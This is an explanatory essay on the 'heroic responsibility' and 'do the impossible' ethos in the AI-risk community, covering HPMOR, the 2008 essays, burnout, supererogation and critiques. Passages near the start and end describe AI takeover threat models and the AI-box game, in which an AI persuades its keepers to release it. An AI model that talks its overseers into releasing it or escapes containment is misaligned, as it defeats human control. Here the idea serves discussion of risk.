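# Heroic responsibility and the "do the impossible" ethos among newcomers to AI risk

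## Where the ethos came from and whom it addressed

The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from a work of Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, and the advice to "shut up and do the impossible" comes from a blog essay he wrote in October 2008. Together they express an attitude that many newcomers to AI risk (people who have recently decided to work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, or are considering it) meet early in their reading. Someone with this attitude holds herself answerable for whether humanity survives the arrival of very capable AI, whatever her job is, and works on the problem even though she can see no way to solve it. Some readers found their life's work this way. Others blame the attitude for exhaustion, crippling guilt, or the conduct of people who thought that saving the world excused them from ordinary rules.

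### People and organisations

Yudkowsky has no university degree and has worked on AI outside universities throughout his career. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with support from a couple of internet entrepreneurs, according to the notes to London Futurists' *The AI disconnect*, a podcast interview with Nate Soares, the institute's current president. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. In the 2000s Yudkowsky called a system that met this standard "Friendly AI".

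Yudkowsky reached most of his readers through blogs. According to a short history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. In March 2009 he moved his posts to LessWrong, a new community blog and forum about how to reason well and act on the results. His essays from those years on reasoning, ethics and AI are known as the Sequences and appeared as a book in 2015. The readers, writers and organisations that grew up around LessWrong make up the rationalist community.

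Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a novel-length fan fiction, in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In it, a scientifically educated Harry applies the lessons of the Sequences to magic. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit from the same circle, has taught reasoning techniques at multi-day workshops. Effective altruism is a separate but overlapping movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money or careers can do the most good. Many of them came to rank AI among their top priorities.

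### The danger, and the empty field

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a machine that can do AI research. Such a machine could improve its own design, the improved version would be better at making the next improvement, and its ability might quickly rise from roughly human to far beyond human. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. Greater intelligence would make the machine better at reaching its goals without making the goals any kinder. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw material and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so designers who got the goal slightly wrong could end up with a system that kills everyone as a side effect. Yudkowsky did not expect an isolated computer to contain it either. His essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* gives the standard reply to that proposal, that a superintelligence would persuade its keepers to let it out.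 All of this is open to dispute, especially the speed of the improvement, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of posts that MIRI later published as a book.

Almost nobody worked on the problem in the 2000s. Most AI researchers were building systems for narrow tasks and thought human-level machines were too remote to plan for. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, another of the October 2008 essays, Yudkowsky lists the answers he got from people who did engage with him. Some told him the work was futile because corporations would build the first AIs and care only about profit, and others because the military would build them as weapons. He was struck that people who believed this shrugged and went on their way. Others advised him to get a doctorate and publish papers on ordinary topics first, so that scientists and investors would listen. He estimated that this would take ten years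 or more.

The call to heroism rests on that neglect. One more person can reasonably leave a danger to others if a thousand competent people are already working on it, but has much less excuse if only five are and the danger is extinction. Yudkowsky concluded in the same essay that the survival of the species might depend on finding "a few people who can do things that are at least a little extraordinary". He had in mind a small, privately funded project, and explicitly did not plan on a majority, or even a tenth, of humanity leaving its comfort zone.

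In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) addressed a narrow audience, warning that attempting the impossible is "definitely not for everyone". He compared it to a poker game in which natural talent only gets you a seat and the chips are years of your life, and he told readers who could not bear to lose those years to do something else. But anyone could read the essays for free, and a serial about Harry Potter was bound to reach people well outside that audience. Some of the later trouble arose because advice meant for a few unusually able and resilient adults also reached readers who were young, anxious or already inclined to blame themselves, and who had no obvious way to tell whether it was meant for them.

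The field has also grown since 2008, when only a handful of people worked on the problem, most of them at Yudkowsky's institute or at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. By 2025 AI safety had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time workers, up from some 400 in 2022, and about 600 of them were in technical research. Research fellowships expect to graduate another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many of those programmes reportedly admit fewer than 3% of applicants. These figures don't show whether the problem is any closer to being solved, but a newcomer who reads that nobody else will take the job is reading an outdated description of the field.

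### The texts in order

The earliest of these essays is "Tsuyoku Naritai!", published in March 2007, whose title is Japanese for "I want to become stronger". Yudkowsky tells readers who have discovered their own biases to reduce them, because people are tempted to take pride in confessing a bias and stop there. "Something to Protect" followed in January 2008.

The core essays of the "impossible" strand appeared within eight days that October, and *Challenging the Difficult* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents them in order. "Trying to Try" distinguishes intending to make an effort from intending to win. "Use the Try Harder, Luke" comes next, followed by the three essays already mentioned, ending with "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" on 8 October. Yudkowsky uses "impossible" to mean that no route to a solution is in sight, a much weaker claim than a proof that none exists.

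He did warn in *Make an Extraordinary Effort* that a man who strains at a heavy weight risks tearing a muscle, while a man who tries something inventive to move a truck may blow it up, along with the bystanders. He also recalls telling a boy who wanted to change the rules of a game for fun that even people who break rules only for overwhelmingly good reasons will have enough trouble to last a lifetime. This is close to what he and his readers came to call an ethical injunction, a rule that you keep even when you conclude that breaking it would do more good.

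The other strand, heroic responsibility, got its name in chapter 75 of HPMOR, where Harry tells Hermione that reporting a problem to a teacher does not end her responsibility for it. LessWrong's reference page *Heroic Responsibility* dates the chapter to March 2015, but that is when it was uploaded to the site. The page also lists a discussion of the idea from August 2012.

The same list shows how the conversation developed once other people joined. Soares published "On saving the world" in January 2014. That October, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg opened "A discussion of heroic responsibility", which drew more than 200 comments. She also defended the sidekick, the community's term for a capable person who prefers to help someone else's mission succeed and who can feel out of place among people who all want to be the hero. In 2017, Ben Hoffman published "Against responsibility" and, eight months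 later, Yudkowsky published "Hero Licensing". The highest-scoring post on the list, with 615 points, is "Pain is not the unit of Effort", published in 2020 by a user called alkjash. Scores from different years are hard to compare because the readership and its voting habits changed, but that is still a lot of approval for a warning about strain.

The argument revived in November 2025, when a LessWrong user writing as Dumbledore's Army posted *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), a reply to a recent explanation of heroic responsibility for outsiders. The reply notes that Martin Luther King could have decided that he was one minister in one church and that a national movement was not his job, and that Osama bin Laden could have left global jihad to others. Both took the job on with similar determination, but their goals differed in worth, so it concludes that admiring someone's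 resolve is no substitute for asking what it serves. Others on the site have gone further and asked whether heroic responsibility helped to justify the race between AI companies, since each company can tell itself that the world is safer if it wins. Posts on the subject continued into 2026, including "The World Keeps Getting Saved and You Don't Notice" and "My Most Costly Delusion".

In these disputes, a pivotal act is a single large action that would end the danger from everyone else's AI projects. Its advocates usually imagine carrying it out with advanced AI. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful actions to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, because the most over-optimistic of them decides for all.

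### Two separate ideas

The two slogans make different demands, though people often combine them and for Yudkowsky they belonged together. Heroic responsibility means holding yourself answerable for whether an outcome happens, whatever your role, and not passing that on to anyone else. LessWrong's page describes it as "the responsibility to get the job done no matter what". Its opposite is ordinary role responsibility, which you meet by doing what your position requires. Doing the impossible means working on a problem with no visible route to a solution while intending to solve it, not just to have tried.

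Heroic responsibility and attempting the impossible can occur separately. Suppose a hospital filing clerk notices that test results sometimes fail to reach patients after they go home. The laboratory and the wards each think the other sends the letters, and sending them isn't the clerk's job. She phones both until one of them agrees to do it, checks a month later, finds that the letters have stopped again, and starts over. She has taken heroic responsibility for an outcome, though it was always clear what would fix the problem. A researcher at the same hospital intends to cure a disease for which nobody has even a promising approach, and she will not settle for an honourable failure. She is attempting the impossible within an ordinary role, because she regards the manufacture of any drug, its price, and whether patients ever receive it as other people's business.

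As Yudkowsky saw it in 2008, both demands applied to AI risk, because reducing it was nobody's job and nobody knew how to do it. Someone who accepts both demands gives up two of the usual reasons for stopping, that her part is done and that she did her best.

The two ideas can also go wrong separately. If the clerk extended her habit to every problem in the hospital, she would have no free evenings and would make many enemies. The researcher could spend thirty years on a question she will never answer. An argument against one habit is not necessarily an argument against the other, which is easy to forget when one person has both.

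### Burnout, scrupulosity and grandiosity

Critics of the ethos tend to name three kinds of psychological harm, sometimes together. Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a loss of effectiveness after prolonged stress at work. Scrupulosity is a persistent, distressing fear of having failed morally, and its clinical form is a kind of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Grandiosity is an exaggerated belief in one's own importance or powers.

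Three hypothetical members of a small research group have different problems. The first is burned out. He has worked most weekends for two years, no longer believes that the project matters, and takes a day to do what used to take an hour, but he may feel no guilt. The second works moderate hours and does good work, but lies awake because she spent an afternoon at the beach while the world was in danger. Reassurance helps her for a day at most, and rest alone will not help her much because she feels guilty about resting. The third sleeps well. He has concluded that the group's success depends on him, that objections show how little the others understand, and that the usual rules were written for people with less at stake. He may be the last of the three to think that anything is wrong, and most of the harm may fall on the people around him.

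Clinicians use the term "inflated responsibility" for the belief that one has pivotal power to cause or prevent a crucial harm. Harry's speech to Hermione sounds much like this. The similarity is a reason to investigate whether reading the speech makes people ill, but it doesn't by itself show whether it does, because people who already feel this way may be the ones who like the speech best.

Even enormous ambition is different from grandiosity. When Soares left software engineering at Google for MIRI in 2014, he wrote that he was turning his skills "towards saving the universe", as London Futurists recall, and added that apparently nobody had ever taught him modesty. A person can say that half jokingly and still judge his abilities and his chances of failure accurately. He becomes grandiose when he takes the size of the task as evidence of his own greatness.

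## Heroic responsibility: owning the outcome, not the role

In chapter 75 of HPMOR, Hermione Granger and several other girls have been standing up to school bullies. Hermione thinks the responsible thing is to report the bullying to Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress. Harry tells her that someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do that, but if Hannah, one of the other girls, gets beaten up anyway, it is no comfort to Hannah that Hermione is no longer at fault. In the speech that LessWrong quotes on its reference page, he then says that whatever happens is always your fault, and that you can't excuse yourself by pointing to the school rules, the person in charge, or even having tried your best. A heroine finishes her job when she has "done whatever it takes to protect the other girls, permanently". Alek's personal essay on responsibility reproduces a longer extract,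 in which Hermione asks Harry whether he is nuts.

Yudkowsky has credited heroic responsibility with things he did himself, though he prefaced the book with a warning that not everything its protagonist does is a lesson in wisdom. In the winter of 2014, his partner had seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns when the days get short. Ordinary light boxes are often too weak to help, so she spent the darkest months in Chile while he ordered 25 LED bulbs to aim at her ceiling as an artificial sky. He remarked that a great many people have the disorder but hardly any of them travel to another continent or build their own lamps, and he doubted that he would have tried either solution without his odd notion of responsibility.

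### The idea as a procedure

Harry describes an attitude, but it is easier to judge as a series of steps. For Hermione they would go roughly like this.

1. Choose an outcome, and word it so that you could tell whether it had happened. "Nobody beats up these girls again" will do. "McGonagall knows about it" won't, because that can be true while the beatings continue.
2. Delegate to anyone better placed than you are. McGonagall can punish bullies and Hermione can't, so telling her is a sensible first move.
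3. Check. A week later, ask the girls whether anything has changed.
4. Escalate if it hasn't, first by going back to McGonagall with details and then by going to the headmaster.
5. Change the method if escalation fails too. If every teacher ignores the reports for the same reason, a further report will probably meet the same end, and Hermione might do better to make sure that no girl walks the corridors alone.
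6. Stop when the outcome holds without your help, or when you judge that you can't get it.

Someone can take heroic responsibility for a problem and still delegate parts of it. Suppose Hermione reports bullying to a teacher, which stops it six times in ten, and a second approach works in half of the remaining cases. If she checks whether the report worked and tries the second approach when it didn't, her chance of success rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If she treated the report as the end of the matter, she wouldn't find out when it had failed.

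Harry's speech excludes the second half of step 6, since he says that the job must get done "no matter what". People who defend the idea today usually include it. They argue that someone who cares about a result, rather than the feeling of striving for it, will notice when her efforts are achieving nothing and redirect them. This changes the idea substantially, because it lets people use their judgment to end a commitment that Harry describes as endless.

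The steps also show that Harry and Hermione may have mostly agreed in principle. One reader of the chapter argued that they should inform McGonagall, monitor the situation and escalate if necessary, and that McGonagall, as Yudkowsky had written her up to then, would probably have acted. Harry doubts this because events at Hogwarts keep surprising the teachers. That is a factual claim about the staff, and Harry could have given Hermione his reasons for distrusting them so that she could check them. Alek calls HPMOR his favourite book but suspects that Harry chose a poor time and place for his remarks.

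### Blame and the next decision

"It's always your fault" is the part of the speech that readers have found hardest to accept. In August 2012 Yudkowsky linked on LessWrong to a Reddit thread about the chapter and recommended the replies, though not the original post. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, which accompany an audio version of the novel, quote a reply by the user PlacidPlatypus, who thought that it doesn't really matter whose fault anything is and wrote that responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it". On this reading, someone who says that something is not her responsibility is only saying that she won't do anything to make it turn out right. The podcast's producer learned much the same principle from his parents, long before the novel. He still regards it as the ideal, though he counts it among the things that once nearly broke him.

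Harry makes his own case later in the book, after a troll kills Hermione. McGonagall begs him to believe that Voldemort killed Hermione and Harry did not. He answers that in a fault analysis there is no point in blaming a part of the system you can't change, just as a man who steps off a cliff shouldn't blame gravity. He blames himself because his own conduct is the only thing he can change by assigning blame.

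Harry is right that someone planning what to do next should look for things she can change. But those often include other people's conduct, and McGonagall's is an example. She has just asked him to hold her responsible, and he tells her what she did wrong. She had threatened to expel any student who left the room, so when Harry begged for an older student to fly out with him and look for Hermione, nobody dared. A teacher who hears that can give a better order next time. Harry insists that she can't learn from experience and that the conversation is therefore pointless, but this is a contemptuous prediction that his analysis of fault doesn't support.

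Game theory distinguishes a person's share of the blame from the difference she can make, which Harry treats as the same thing. The Shapley value is a standard way to divide credit or blame for a joint result. It is the average of what each person adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the people involved could join. Suppose that any one of three teachers could have stopped a fight alone, and none did. In every order, the first teacher to join adds the whole result and the others add nothing. Each teacher comes first in a third of the orders, so each bears a third of the blame. Yet any one of them who sees that the other two aren't going to act can prevent all of the harm by stepping in, even though her share of the blame is only a third. If she tells herself that it is entirely her fault, she believes something false, even if the belief makes her act.

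HPMOR's *Chapter 91* has examples of both kinds of thinking. Harry sits outside the room where Hermione's body lies and realises that he could have shouted for a Time-Turner, a device for travelling a few hours into the past, and got a warning to a teacher long before the troll reached her. He drafts a general rule about time travel from the mistake. This is useful, and he can do it without hating himself. Some hours earlier, he was visited by Severus Snape, a teacher who has blamed himself for years for the death of Harry's mother. Snape wondered whether McGonagall meant him as a warning of where Harry would end up if he blamed himself for Hermione's death. Harry brushed him off, but Yudkowsky himself had put the objection into the story.

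Some readers in 2012 explained the distinction by point of view. People judge each other to decide whom to trust and whom to reproach. Harry judges himself in the same way, and adds the rule that any failure makes him a bad boy. He could stop judging himself and still decide what to do next, and someone who does this keeps nearly everything useful in the speech.

### A nurse and a shipping clerk

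Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg was a hospital nurse when she opened the 2014 discussion on LessWrong. She described a 600-pound patient in heart failure, with fluid backing up into his lungs. Diuretics, which make the kidneys shed water, weren't working at his current dose, and a higher dose could have destroyed what kidney function he had left and made him deaf. Normally the doctor would have put him on a ventilator by about the third day. The doctor was putting it off because for this man it probably meant six months in hospital and a tracheotomy (a breathing hole in the windpipe).

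A nurse meets her role responsibility here by giving the drugs, watching the patient and reporting any change. If she takes heroic responsibility for the patient's survival, she also wants to know what would make the doctor change the plan. She watches for that, tells the doctor when it happens, and goes to someone senior if he ignores her. But the procedure may well end at the third step. Dixon-Luinenburg was not sure that she and the doctor disagreed about much, and she thought he had a good reason to wait. A nurse who checks the doctor's decision and finds it sound has fully met her heroic responsibility. If she fights for the ventilator anyway, she is trusting her own judgment over that of someone with more training.

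She also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander on being a hospital intern. A specialist who doesn't know how to perform a scan tells him to order one. A technician does the scan with little idea why, a pharmacist who has barely heard of the patient works out the dose of a drug, and a nurse who knows none of this gives it. The patient improves. Nobody involved understands the whole process, but it works because each person can rely on the others. If everyone reopened every decision, the hospital would stop functioning. Holding anyone accountable would also be harder, because after a mistake Alice could say that Bob, Carol and Dan were equally responsible for not noticing it. So a nurse who takes responsibility for her patient's recovery has to count damage to the hospital's routines among the harms of interfering.

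A hospital can also suffer when its staff take heroic responsibility. Some wards get through each night only because one nurse skips her breaks to hunt down missing supplies. Her patients do better, but managers have little reason to fix the shortages while she does this. Harry's word "permanently" also fits some goals much better than others. An inventor has to succeed only once, whereas patients need care every day, however determined their nurses are.

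Dixon-Luinenburg accepted the idea for herself and thought it would probably take her out of nursing. She did not think it would help her colleagues, who were competent and cared about their work. She expected them to feel that she looked down on them, or to take the idea to heart and burn out. As a consequentialist, she judged acts by their results, so she decided not to tell them about it.

E. D. Morel's case is more dramatic. In 1891 he became a clerk at Elder Dempster, a Liverpool shipping line that served the Congo, then the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. Morel noticed that the ships carried rubber and other valuable goods out of the Congo and carried guns and manacles in. Traders buying the rubber would have had to send something in exchange, so he concluded that nobody was paying for it and that armed men were forcing the Congolese to hand it over. Noticing that the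 cargo was odd and investigating why were not part of a clerk's job.

Morel went through every step on the list. He raised the matter inside the company, without success. In 1901 he left and began to campaign in print, and in 1904 he founded the Congo Reform Association with allies who included Roger Casement, a British consul who had investigated the abuses in the Congo. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908, but Morel did not stop then, and the association continued until 1913, when it judged that the reforms had taken hold.

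The nurse could trust her hospital because it was trying to make the patient well, so its delays and refusals were evidence about what was good for him. Morel couldn't trust the shipping line, which profited from the trade he wanted to stop. He could have escalated within it for the rest of his life without stopping it. He also needed people who were only doing their jobs, such as Casement, who looked into the Congo as part of his official duty as consul. We tell Morel's story because he was right. Other clerks must have seen a sinister pattern in shipping records, given up their posts and turned out to be wrong, but nobody cites them as examples.

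### Which problems, and by what means?

Many of the world's problems will not be solved by the people formally in charge of them, or by anyone else. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has contributed to LessWrong since its early days, pointed out in 2025 that if a problem becomes yours whenever nobody else will solve it, then all of these problems are yours, which is absurd. Nearly two people die every second, and a person who took Harry literally would be at fault for each death, even those she had no time to prevent.

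The usual reply is that nobody can assign you heroic responsibility, because you take it on by choice. Once you choose a problem, you are responsible for all of it, including the parts in other people's departments. The clerk in the earlier example took responsibility for the hospital's missing letters, but not for its parking or for the hospital across town.

The reply is sensible but hard to reconcile with "whatever happens, no matter what". It also leaves open which problem to choose. Dai asked whether the idea meant picking the problem where an hour of work does the most good, or the one that best suits your abilities, and if so how it differed from standard effective altruism advice. Heroic responsibility seems to begin after that choice. It concerns how you carry a project through, so you could apply it consistently to a project that was not worth doing.

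Alek offers two reasons for taking on more than you otherwise would. The first is that most people do what others expect of them and never ask what needs doing, so if you have noticed something that needs doing, you may be the only candidate. The second, for when he feels unqualified, draws on functional decision theory, in which you choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons as you do. If he declines a hard and useful task because better people exist, everyone like him declines it too, and only the work those better people have time for gets done. This is a good argument against false modesty, but the same theory also supports a warning against overconfidence. A policy of stepping forward whenever you feel qualified also brings forward people who wrongly believe they are qualified, and the harm can be serious when many people adopt it at once.

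Some of Harry's critics accuse him of a sort of ethical solipsism, because he talks as if he were the only person with moral responsibility and everyone else's behaviour were just a consequence of his own. He comes close to admitting it when he tells McGonagall that people like her aren't responsible for anything and people like him are. His defenders answer that a beating hurts Hannah just as much whether a teacher or Harry should have prevented it, so it would be strange for him to care only about harms that would be his fault.

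That is true, but he doesn't have to treat teachers as part of the background. Even just to make a plan, he has to predict what other people will do, and he will predict badly if he assumes that they only ever play roles. Some may already be working on the problem, and others would help if he asked politely, or know something he doesn't. *Chapter 91* reveals that Snape had been secretly leaving notes to tell Hermione where the bullies' fights would be, so Harry had an ally among the staff without knowing it.

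The most serious objection to heroic responsibility is that it seems to permit anything. In HPMOR, Harry says that following the rules is no excuse and that a heroine does whatever it takes. Grief pushes him further. When his father forbids him to hurt anyone, he replies that neither police nor soldiers can work that way, and that a hero who follows Batman's code wrongs the public unless he can keep them all safe while obeying it. Harry is now rejecting a limit on violence with the same reasoning he used earlier to ignore a school rule.

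Defenders reply that ethical injunctions still apply. They read heroic responsibility as a demand to search very hard for a method among those that decent people allow themselves. There is a case for keeping such a rule against your own reasoning even if the rule sometimes gives a worse result. Suppose that a hundred people each conclude that they must commit a serious fraud for the good of humanity, and that ninety-five of them are mistaken. All of them feel equally sure, so none can tell which group they are in. Unless a justified fraud does more than nineteen times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the hundred do better if they all keep the rule. The numbers are invented, but the mistaken plausibly outnumber the rest, since people are good at finding noble reasons for things that would also bring them money or power.

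With this amendment, the job no longer has to get done "no matter what". If the only remaining way to protect the girls is monstrous, Hermione has to accept that she has failed. Someone also has to decide which rules are beyond reconsideration, because if every rule were, we would be back to role responsibility. Nearly everyone would include the rule against murder but not a school curfew. Morel used what he had learned at work to attack his employer's trade. A strict view of an employee's loyalty would forbid that, but few people now think he should have kept quiet. Alek relies less on rules than on a habit of asking whether one's beliefs are true. He calls some kinds of responsibility extremely dangerous, and wonders, without claiming to know, whether Sam Altman of OpenAI is building powerful AI because he feels responsible for curing cancer. But this habit is weaker protection than a rule,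 because the person examining his beliefs is the one who may have gone wrong.

### Is it owed?

Philosophers call a good act that goes beyond duty supererogatory. *Virtue and Heroism* (Julia Annas, 2016) explains why they need the word. Moral theories that aim to tell people what to do usually sort acts into the required, the forbidden and the permissible. Nobody can demand that you throw yourself on a live grenade to save the soldiers around you, so doing it seems to be merely permissible, like eating cereal for breakfast. But it sounds insulting to say that it was all right to do and all right not to do. J. O. Urmson made this point with the same example in his 1958 article "Saints and Heroes". We admire the soldier, and we don't blame his comrades for staying where they were.

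The word "supererogation" goes back to the parable of the Good Samaritan in the Latin Bible. In the later Middle Ages some churchmen used the idea to defend the sale of indulgences, and during the Reformation Catholics and Protestants fought over whether anyone can do more than God requires. The Church of England's articles of religion said that it was arrogant and impious to teach that one could. Harry's view resembles the Protestant one, at least in structure, because he holds that however much Hermione does, she will have done no more than her job.

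Some modern theories reach the same conclusion without God, by holding that you ought to do whatever is best. On that view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade did the right thing and everyone else in the trench failed to. Annas objects that this makes heroic conduct the minimum standard, and that ordinary people can't live by a theory that requires all of them to change their lives utterly and become what we now call heroes.

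Harry wavers between the two positions. He rebukes Hermione for not thinking responsibly, which makes sense only if she owes the girls more than a report to a teacher. But he also says that this is what *being a heroine* means, as if she were free to decline the part. The people who answered Dai took the second position. In their version, you don't have to take on a problem, but once you do, you have to see it through. This is something like a promise. Nobody has to promise to help a friend move house, but someone who has promised can't stay in bed because it is raining. The comparison is imperfect because a friend can release you from a promise, whereas with a vow to yourself you have to decide on your own when you have honourably finished, and people who are hard on themselves may never decide that they have.

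Annas also notes, following the religion scholar Andrew Flescher, that real heroes rarely describe what they did as optional. People who hid Jews during the Holocaust said afterwards that they had done nothing unusual and that anyone in their place would have done the same. Urmson thought that a soldier who survived the grenade and said "I only did my duty" would be showing a modesty so excessive that it looked false. Annas finds it unsatisfactory to hold up the rescuers as models while refusing to believe their account of what they did.

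Heroic responsibility offers a partial solution if people apply it only to themselves. A rescuer can truthfully say that she had to do it, meaning that she had settled on an outcome and could not live with stopping before she achieved it. This does not imply that the neighbours who did nothing broke a duty we would blame them for breaking. The rescuers thought that anyone would have done as they did, but Harry tells McGonagall that normal people just play roles. Annas remarks that if a hero explained that he had known he was good enough to do it, unlike other people, we would begin to doubt his heroism and suspect arrogance.

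### Does it add anything?

Heroic responsibility is a remedy for the human tendency to hand a problem to somebody else, feel relieved and lose track of it. A person can believe in consequentialism for years without noticing that she does this. Readers have often said that heroic responsibility is only consequentialism under a grander name. That is correct for an ideal agent, who would choose every act for its expected results and so would check whether the teacher had acted, without needing a special word for it. But people who aren't consequentialists can practice heroic responsibility too. Someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever the results can still phone to ask whether the letters went out. And a consequentialist shouldn't always practice it, as Dixon-Luinenburg concluded about her colleagues.

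Heroic responsibility is hard to distinguish from ordinary initiative. The explanation for outsiders that revived the argument in November 2025 used the example of a woman who owns a car dealership. When she sells a car with a faulty part, her staff pass the complaint from sales to legal to the garage to finance and back to the garage. Fixing the problem is nobody's job, so it becomes hers. She pays Bob to run the advertisements, but he sometimes fails to run them, so she also has to make sure he does his job. When she replaces Bob with an outside agency that has the same trouble, she has to chase the problem through the bureaucracy of a company she doesn't control. In each case it makes no difference whose fault it is, because she is the one who will lose money.

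Several readers objected that this was just running a business, since everybody expects an owner to answer for her dealership, and she keeps the profits. They thought "heroic" should describe people from whom nobody expects anything, and gave the example of an intern in the legal department who sees the complaint going round and visits each department head until one agrees to deal with it. If the department heads are too proud to take advice from an intern, she finds a way to let one of them believe it was his own idea. The writer who gave the dealership example replied that he had only wanted to explain the concept, and that whether people without authority should adopt it was a separate question.

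The critics have the stronger argument. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the American nuclear navy, taught that an officer may delegate his responsibility and still has all of it. That already covers Bob and the agency, but Rickover meant responsibility that is "rightfully yours", which comes with a post. Harry asks Hermione to hold herself to an owner's standard without a post. Initiative gets her to McGonagall's office, but she needs something more to come back a week later and ask what happened, and then to ask again, when nobody would think less of her for letting it go.

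That is also why organisations don't always welcome it. Some owners complain that they can't find employees who will see a task through without supervision, while others dislike staff taking charge of matters the owners want to control. The intern who asks why nobody is responsible for a complaint may find that a manager has been neglecting his work, or stealing, and he will have more power than she does. If she succeeds, her employer may never learn that there was anything to fix. And if a company lists "heroic responsibility" among its values, its staff will probably think it wants more work for the same pay.

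## Doing the impossible: a method for problems with no visible solution

Hermione never quite runs out of things to try. If one teacher ignores her, she can go to another teacher or the headmaster, or arrange an escort for the girls herself. Yudkowsky's essays of October 2008 are for people who have nothing left to try, because they can already see that every approach they can think of would fail. He had been in that position with AI since the late 1990s, and the essays explain how he thought people in it should work.

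### Four levels of effort

Yudkowsky ranks four kinds of effort from lowest to highest. The first is *tsuyoku naritai*, wanting to become stronger. The second is *isshokenmei*, a desperate effort made as if your life depended on it. The third is an extraordinary effort, in which you do something nobody trained you to do, and the fourth is doing the impossible.

In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he compares them using the AI-box game, which he devised for people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless on an isolated computer. One player pretends to be the AI, and the other is a gatekeeper who has already decided not to release it. They exchange typed messages, and the gatekeeper wins if he is still refusing at the end. Suppose you have to play the AI and can't think of anything to say that would work.

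If you only want to become stronger, you play, lose, work out your mistakes and do better next time. This is the least demanding of the four, though more stressful than being content with who you are. But you might improve for years without winning, and some problems don't allow a second attempt.

A desperate effort takes a great burst of willpower. For example, you might argue for longer and more passionately, but with the same arguments. A problem looks impossible when no method you know leads to a solution, so pushing harder on those methods doesn't help. Yudkowsky admired Japan for having a word for desperate effort, which he traced to the loyalty a samurai gave in return for his position. One reader of *Make an Extraordinary Effort* replied that Japanese schoolchildren learn the word by rote, and that a parent who says it before an exam means little more than "try your best".

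An extraordinary effort takes thought as well as will, and you may no longer be sure that you are doing the right thing. It can also hurt other people. Yudkowsky contrasts a businessman who works desperately to avoid bankruptcy with one who goes to extraordinary lengths for a profit because he has an embezzlement to hide. You may also still be thinking conventionally afterwards. You could truthfully say you had left your comfort zone after brainstorming for five minutes and coming up with some wacky ideas, even if none of them was any good.

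At the fourth level that report is worthless, because you have finished only when you are out. You know all the reasons why you can't win and you have to win anyway, and Yudkowsky called the strain of this an "awful tension". He thought it was more draining than any lesser kind of effort, but he saw no merit in suffering it unnecessarily. In his view, anyone who could reduce the strain should do so, and anyone who found a real shortcut could take it, though he had never found one himself.

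### Trying to try

A week earlier, Yudkowsky had argued in *Trying to Try* that making a good effort is the wrong goal. The essay begins with Yoda, the Jedi master in Star Wars, telling his pupil Luke that there is no try. Yudkowsky had once thought this stupid, because no plan is certain to work and nobody can succeed just by choosing to. He later decided that Yoda had noticed people swapping a hard goal for an easy one.

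If you say you are going to flip a switch, you mean that you will look for the plan most likely to flip it and then carry it out. If you say you are going to *try* to flip it, you usually mean the same thing and are just admitting that you might fail. But you may have slipped into aiming only to have a plan that might work, and the first plan you think of will satisfy that. Someone who only wants to try to make a million dollars can do so by buying a lottery ticket, and if she had only one dollar left after lunch, that even counts as trying her best.

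Anyone can see whether the switch has moved, but usually only you judge whether you did your best, and you will probably be lenient. For the same reason, Yudkowsky prefers the question "What needs to be done?" to "What can I do?" People tend to answer the second question with whatever they can manage without inconvenience, when what needs doing might cost three times their savings.

He supports all this with examples rather than experiments, and some of his first readers disagreed. One reader had tried and failed to become a historian, then became a mathematician. He could have given up sleep for history, but thought this would have been foolish when another career was open to him. That is a good reason for half-hearted attempts while you are still choosing among goals, but less of an objection once you have settled on a goal you can't replace.

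Another reader tried things to gain information. If his first rocket blew up, he would launch a second, knowing it might blow up too, but with instruments to record what happened. He had a real goal, the data, and could tell whether he had got it, so he was not making excuses in advance. An attempt that will probably fail can therefore still be honest. A researcher can check hers by asking what she expects to learn from it. If she can't answer, she may only be trying so that she can say she tried.

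A third reader felt that saying "I will do it" about something unlikely would be dishonest overconfidence. Yudkowsky answered in the later essay by separating what you intend from what you predict.

### How to start on an impossible problem

Yudkowsky's method begins with the word "impossible", which he takes to mean only that he sees no way to do something. He meant the method for subjects that people are still confused about, such as the nature of intelligence. Someone who is confused can't tell how much work will remain once the confusion clears. It may be far less than she fears, but she won't find out if she gives up at once. The method does not apply where people understand a subject well enough to rule something out. For example, we know how gears work, so we can show that no arrangement of them will run for ever without power.

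Yudkowsky gives an example from his own life of a problem that looked less impossible after a year of thinking. In 1998 he wrote a long proposal for an AI that could improve itself. Brian Atkins, an entrepreneur who had just sold a company and later became MIRI's first funder, asked whether a team of reasonable size could build it. Yudkowsky said it would take thirty years and a Manhattan Project. A year or two later, having heard about open-source software, he thought a small organisation could at least do some preliminary work, and this was how MIRI began.

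But he also says the resulting strategy was "entirely wrong". A problem can start to look easier because you understand it better or because you have talked yourself into a bad plan, and by his own account his first success with the method was a case of the latter. His workload didn't shrink either, because as individual problems became less frightening, he took on others he had dismissed as impossible, including making an AI friendly at all.

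The next step is to say exactly why the problem can't be solved, then test every idea against that reason. In the AI-box game, the reason is that the gatekeeper can keep saying no. Some people who heard about the game guessed that Yudkowsky had threatened to destroy the world once he got out, or had offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. A gatekeeper can say no to either. These people had forgotten the obstacle, so they stopped at the first idea that sounded like an answer.

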